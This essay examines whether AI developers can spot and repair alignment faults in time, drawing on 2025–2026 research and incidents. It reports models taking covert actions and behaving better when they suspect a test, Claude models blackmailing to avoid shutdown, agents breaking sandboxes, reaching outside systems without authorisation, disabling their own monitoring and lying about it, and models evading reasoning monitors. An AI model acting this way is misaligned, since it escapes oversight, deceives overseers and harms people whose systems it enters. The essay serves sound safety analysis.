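In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. They taught the models written principles against deception and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 kinds of test unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

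That looks like a fix that holds in new situations, but the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that the more aware a model was of this, the less often it acted covertly. They could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement, and nobody knows how large a part. Some of the 12.6-point fall may therefore disappear when a model believes its actions are real.

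An AI system can also score well while pursuing the kind of unintended goal that Soares warned about. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Its record in training was perfect, and only moving the coin would have revealed the mistake.

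OpenAI's other attempts to reduce deception show that the measured improvement can depend on the test. The company rewarded GPT-5's reasoning model for admitting that it could not complete a task, for example because a tool was broken or an image was missing. Deceptive answers about missing images fell from 87% for o3 to 9%, and those in a test with broken browsing tools fell from 61% to 11%. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions that have no proper answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. These tests measure somewhat different things, but the gains were largest where the test most resembled the training.

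Anthropic has studied this difference more directly. In 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to stop. They averaged its behaviour over three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

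| Extra training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | about 3% |
| A much larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last two rows have the same score, but the advice examples used about one twenty-eighth as much text and looked much less like the test. The model trained on them also did best in a broader behavioural assessment. By contrast, training on imitations of the test lowered the measured rate without reducing misalignment on other measures. Anthropic used such imitations to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, a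 problem that the blackmail test alone would not have revealed.

The researchers also identified a likely cause. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that when it acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from the internet and fiction about how AI systems behave. The experiments support this explanation. Adding tools to the safety training helped even when the model didn't need them, and so did training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. The improvement survived later rounds of training. Of these attempts, this one comes closest to a repair, and it is good evidence for Shah's view that developers can learn about causes from early failures. The work took about a year, and the researchers measured the result mostly in simulations.

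### Agents with access to real systems

A model that has stopped blackmailing people in simulations may still take unauthorized actions when it has real work to do. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this made its real behaviour harder to predict.

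The rate fell more than twelvefold, but 3.1% is not negligible for a system that people use all day. If an agent met 100 such opportunities and each carried an independent 3.1% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be about 96%. This isn't a forecast, since real work presumably offers fewer such opportunities than a weakened sandbox, but it shows that a fix can prevent most violations and still leave many.

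Developers can't start to fix a failure until they know about it, which can take months. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by searching roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of records, and in August 2026 the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

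By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two more, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). In both, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task, but it had no satisfying explanation. Without an explanation, it could block the particular action but could hardly know what else the same cause might produce.

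Qi and colleagues built simulations based on real incidents like these, including one that OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had reported. Hacker-Opus also attacked outside systems in the simulations. They tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. If they are right, the incidents result partly from a fault that developers have known about for years and have not managed to remove.

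OpenAI has become more careful about what it infers from a good result. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it updated the card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Why the quick response is usually a patch

Even a company that wants to fix a fault may find it difficult. Shah, who now leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a model like Google's Gemini has a single set of weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which must satisfy probably a hundred requirements at once. The model has to follow instructions, behave safely, run fast and speak many languages, and a change meant to improve one of these can unexpectedly damage another. The GPT-4o update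 went wrong in much the same way, when OpenAI combined changes that had looked good separately.

When the interviewer asked whether this made it hard to respond quickly to new safety problems, Shah agreed that it did to some extent. To respond quickly, developers mostly adjust filters outside the model, which can target particular prompts or problems, rather than change the model's weights. Shah acknowledged that filters cannot solve everything. If a model has learned to cheat, for example, a filter may catch some of the cheating, but it won't reduce the model's tendency to cheat.

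He said that Google DeepMind cares about safety but can make only a few safety improvements at a time. He therefore advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic. He said that anyone who wants a change should explain exactly what the company needs to do and why this will not harm its other goals.

Researchers also change their minds about which changes to training are good. Shah recalled that two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of training models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with alignment research. Many now want to remove such writing from the training data, because it might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or to get around safeguards. A company that had rushed to follow the earlier advice and retrain its models might have made them worse.

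In 2019, DF worried about what would happen if a real fix took much longer than a partial one. The real fix for GPT-4o's sycophancy did take much longer. OpenAI changed the system prompt within about two days of completing the release and started to restore the old version the day after, but took more than three months to release a model it had trained to be less sycophantic.

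## Is there still enough time and visibility to correct problems?

Developers' better repairs so far have taken between a few months and about a year. To keep correcting faults this way in much stronger systems, developers must have enough time between one system and the next, be able to see the faults, and be willing to hold a system back while they work on it.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

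Shah still thinks a capability jump is unlikely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded on 4 December 2025, he said that AI development had been fairly smooth and that developers could predict roughly how capable the next model would be. But he expects an intelligence explosion at some point, in which AI systems speed up AI research and the better systems that result speed it up further. He thinks progress would still be smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, but fast in calendar time because AI would supply so much of the labour.

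Suppose that each new model takes 100 person-years of research. A company with 100 researchers needs a year per model. If AI systems do the work of 10,000 researchers, and the company has enough computing power for their experiments, it needs less than four days. Even if each model improves on the last by no more than before, people no longer have months to study it before the next one arrives.

Shah expects the change to take years rather than months once AI systems barely match human researchers, because the first automated researchers will probably be slow and expensive. He thought even that point might be a decade away. Until then, he sees AI mostly as a tool, like the software that replaced hand-drawn circuits in chip design, which made engineers far more productive without setting off runaway progress. He also said the best way to find out whether progress is speeding up is to measure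 it.

### Has progress jumped?

Shah helped to develop one such measure. Any single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models score close to zero on it and strong ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test results. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

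where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers looked for the values that best fit all the results at once. They left release dates out of this calculation, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

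On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on average, but the pace nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This came several months before the rise of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers think those models probably explain why a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the graph was a nice straight line, but that description seems too simple given the change of pace in spring 2024.

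Progress sped up but did not jump. GPT-4o scored 1.77 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 2.16. That gap equals about eight and a half months of progress at the average pace.

This method could also give some warning of a future acceleration. In simulations under realistic conditions, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed, so Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to decide when to investigate further.

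More recent evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's estimate from Anthropic's own capability index was 1.9 times, but this fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

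METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

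Some readers of the assessment interpreted the speed-up differently. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic's models improved substantially with the first Mythos model and then kept improving about 1.6 times as fast as before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the same forum, argued that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps both speed-ups came just from training reasoning models on a large scale, which Anthropic did later than OpenAI. If so, each company has had a single speed-up, and AI's help with research may explain less of Anthropic's than METR thinks.

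OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. In November 2026, the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further to reason and follow instructions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

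gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. This would make the figures weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research. But it is not entirely reassuring about smoothness, since it means that two years of steady work can reach the models within a few months.

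Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Conversely, two indices of tested ability show no break to match the recent one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output.

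None of this resembles the jump that worried Shah most in 2019, from below human level to far beyond it within a week. The evidence also fits Gleave's expectation that whoever trained an impressive system would already have trained one almost as good. But Gleave had counted on a slowdown in deep learning to give researchers more time to diagnose faults, and he was wrong to think in 2019 that one was under way.

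### Can alignment research keep up?

If progress is twice as fast and repairs take as long as before, models will advance twice as far between the discovery of a fault and its repair. Shah answers that AI will speed up repairs too. He is referring to prosaic alignment, the use of ordinary machine-learning research to fix faults in current models and those expected soon. He argues that this work is so similar to research on making models more capable that an AI system able to automate one should be able to automate most of the other. Companies would have to be willing to devote computing power to the alignment work. Shah grants that the two kinds of research differ more today, but he expects the differences to be small by the time AI can do either on its own.

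Hubinger also wants AI systems to do most of the work on the hardest alignment problems. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he warned that people still need to work on those problems now. Developers must first align the AI systems that will do this research, which may require solving some of the same problems. They also need to understand the research well enough to tell whether the systems are doing it well. And if developers are in a race, they may not have time to leave everything to the end.

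Shah worries more about governance. It takes different skills from machine-learning research, so AI systems that are very good at that research may not help much with governance. Governments may also be unwilling to use these systems, or their own rules may forbid it. He could not name the problems that would need government action during very rapid change, but said it would be shocking if there were none. Speeding up governance was one of the two things he would work on if he had to change careers.

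### Can developers still see what models are doing?

In 2019 Shah forecast that the insides of neural networks would become easier to interpret as systems got stronger, because the systems would learn human concepts, at least until they moved on to alien ones. By 2025 he was relying heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which is easier to inspect. Developers can read this text or have another model search it for signs of misbehaviour.

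He thinks this will stay useful for two reasons. The first is that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in a row without writing anything down. Information passes through a fixed series of layers, and a result from a later layer can get back to an earlier one only through the words the model writes. The model therefore has to write down some of its reasoning when a task needs a long chain of steps. Developers have a strong economic reason to keep this design, because it lets them train models on chips that do many calculations in parallel.

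His second reason is that models learn to reason from human writing. Later training by reward is much less efficient, so he doubts that it could soon teach them a private language in which they reason equally well. Some researchers have tried letting a model feed a range of possible next words back into itself instead of choosing one. Shah thinks people could still follow this reasoning by looking at the few most likely words, and could then delete the rest to check whether the model performed as well as before. His median guess was that monitoring written reasoning would remain useful for another four or five years, longer than many of his colleagues expected.

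This argument applies best to harmful plans that require a lot of reasoning. A model may need very little reasoning to notice that a task looks like a test and that it had better behave. Hubinger doubts that a model's written reasoning will generally reveal its intentions when the model doesn't need to write them down, and he would rather train models to report their intentions honestly. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

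Hubinger has more hope for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. He expects models to become harder to judge by their behaviour as they improve, but sees no similar reason why their thoughts must become harder to inspect. A more capable model can pretend more convincingly in a test, but it may be no better at avoiding the thought that it is pretending. If interpretability can detect that thought, developers can keep learning from failures even when the model's behaviour reveals little. This claim is weaker than Shah's 2019 forecast because Hubinger does not say that inspection will get easier.

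Developers would need some such method because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, a tendency researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Passing a test could be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can suspect it is being tested. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one that never suspects a test fails half the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5%. Now suppose a dangerous model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves safely when it does. It will pass 98% of the time, so a pass lowers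 the chance only to 9.8%. The model would have to pass about 34 independent tests of this kind to provide as much evidence of safety as one pass did in the first case.

That is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it is not, or behave the same way regardless. It might also suspect a test during real work and behave well there. The institute's figure makes good test results less informative, but given these possibilities, it does not show that Mythos 5.2 is dangerous. Hubinger suggests testing models on records of how companies use them, which are harder to tell from real work. He thinks even this will eventually stop working, because past use differs from future use.

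### What good behaviour today can show

Shah and Hubinger both think that success with current models is little evidence of success with superhuman ones. Shah first became worried about systems whose arguments people would struggle to follow, or whose reasoning they could not understand. He said current models are not like that, so developers have not yet faced the problems that worried him.

Hubinger considers current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried. When a person can read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, developers can correct the model and check again. If a model is much smarter than they are, they may have no reliable way to know whether a correction worked. They would then have to choose a training process they were confident would produce an aligned model, without being able to check the result. Hubinger calls this "one-shotting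 alignment". He proposes practising beforehand on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, so that they know the right answer.

Although they agree about this, Shah thinks catastrophe is unlikely and Hubinger thinks the hard version of the problem is still very possible. They disagree largely about what training will do to a model's goals. In early 2024 Hubinger gave a 20 to 25% chance that training by reward on long tasks would become a catastrophic problem, and he still considers such training the most concerning threat. For instance, a model trained to run a business for years would earn more reward by gathering resources and influence. It might develop long-term goals of its own and hide them during training. He thinks companies are clearly moving towards this kind of training because it would be so valuable.

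Shah expects companies to train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week, or a month at most. Like other optimists, he thinks such short tasks are more likely to produce a model that cheats for a high score than one whose goal is to take over the world. But he accepts that goals learned on short tasks might extend to longer ones.

Hubinger did become less worried that simply training larger models to predict text would make them catastrophically misaligned. He lowered his estimate of the chance from 5–10% to 1–5% after companies had trained much larger models without that happening.

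### Will companies wait?

Shah argued in 2019 that a company would be among the victims of its own AI system. That is a good reason for all companies to slow down together, but a weaker reason for one to stop alone, because if a rival builds the dangerous system anyway, the company that stopped is no safer.

Anthropic's first safety policy contained strong commitments about what it would do as its models became more dangerous. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision cited by the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Shah had told 80,000 Hours two months earlier that such promises don't bind companies, which can rewrite them. He also thought companies were often right to do so, since researchers keep changing their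 minds about what is safest. He would rather have outside auditors with enough access to judge what companies actually do.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

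A company's safety staff can warn its leaders but may not be able to stop them. Shah said his team at Google DeepMind has an advisory role, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule its advice not to release a model. He did not think it would be healthy for his team to have a veto, because he sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. So DF's 2019 worry about one person deploying too soon still applies, although Shah expects leaders to listen to a team that raises a serious problem.

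In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. According to the article, both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

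This is some evidence for Shah's view, since people who see a danger do hesitate. But keeping a model inside the company does not remove the danger, as Anthropic said. Shah argued in 2025 that a misaligned model could cause more trouble inside a company, where it has more permissions. A model held back from the public can still help build its successor.

Company leaders have proposed slowing down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out drawbacks. For example, pretraining loss does not capture what a model learns from later reinforcement learning, so a company could stay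 within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings alignment problems of its own.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. One of Christiano's reasons for hope in 2019 was that people might decline to build a dangerous system. These proposals are a modest step in that direction, but they depend on governments and competitors acting in time.

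A wait of 60 to 90 days would give people time to test a model and perhaps find a serious fault. But OpenAI took longer than that to release a less sycophantic model after the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic needed about a year to deal with blackmail by its models. Unless AI makes alignment research much faster, a company that found a serious fault would probably have to wait longer than the plan requires to fix it.
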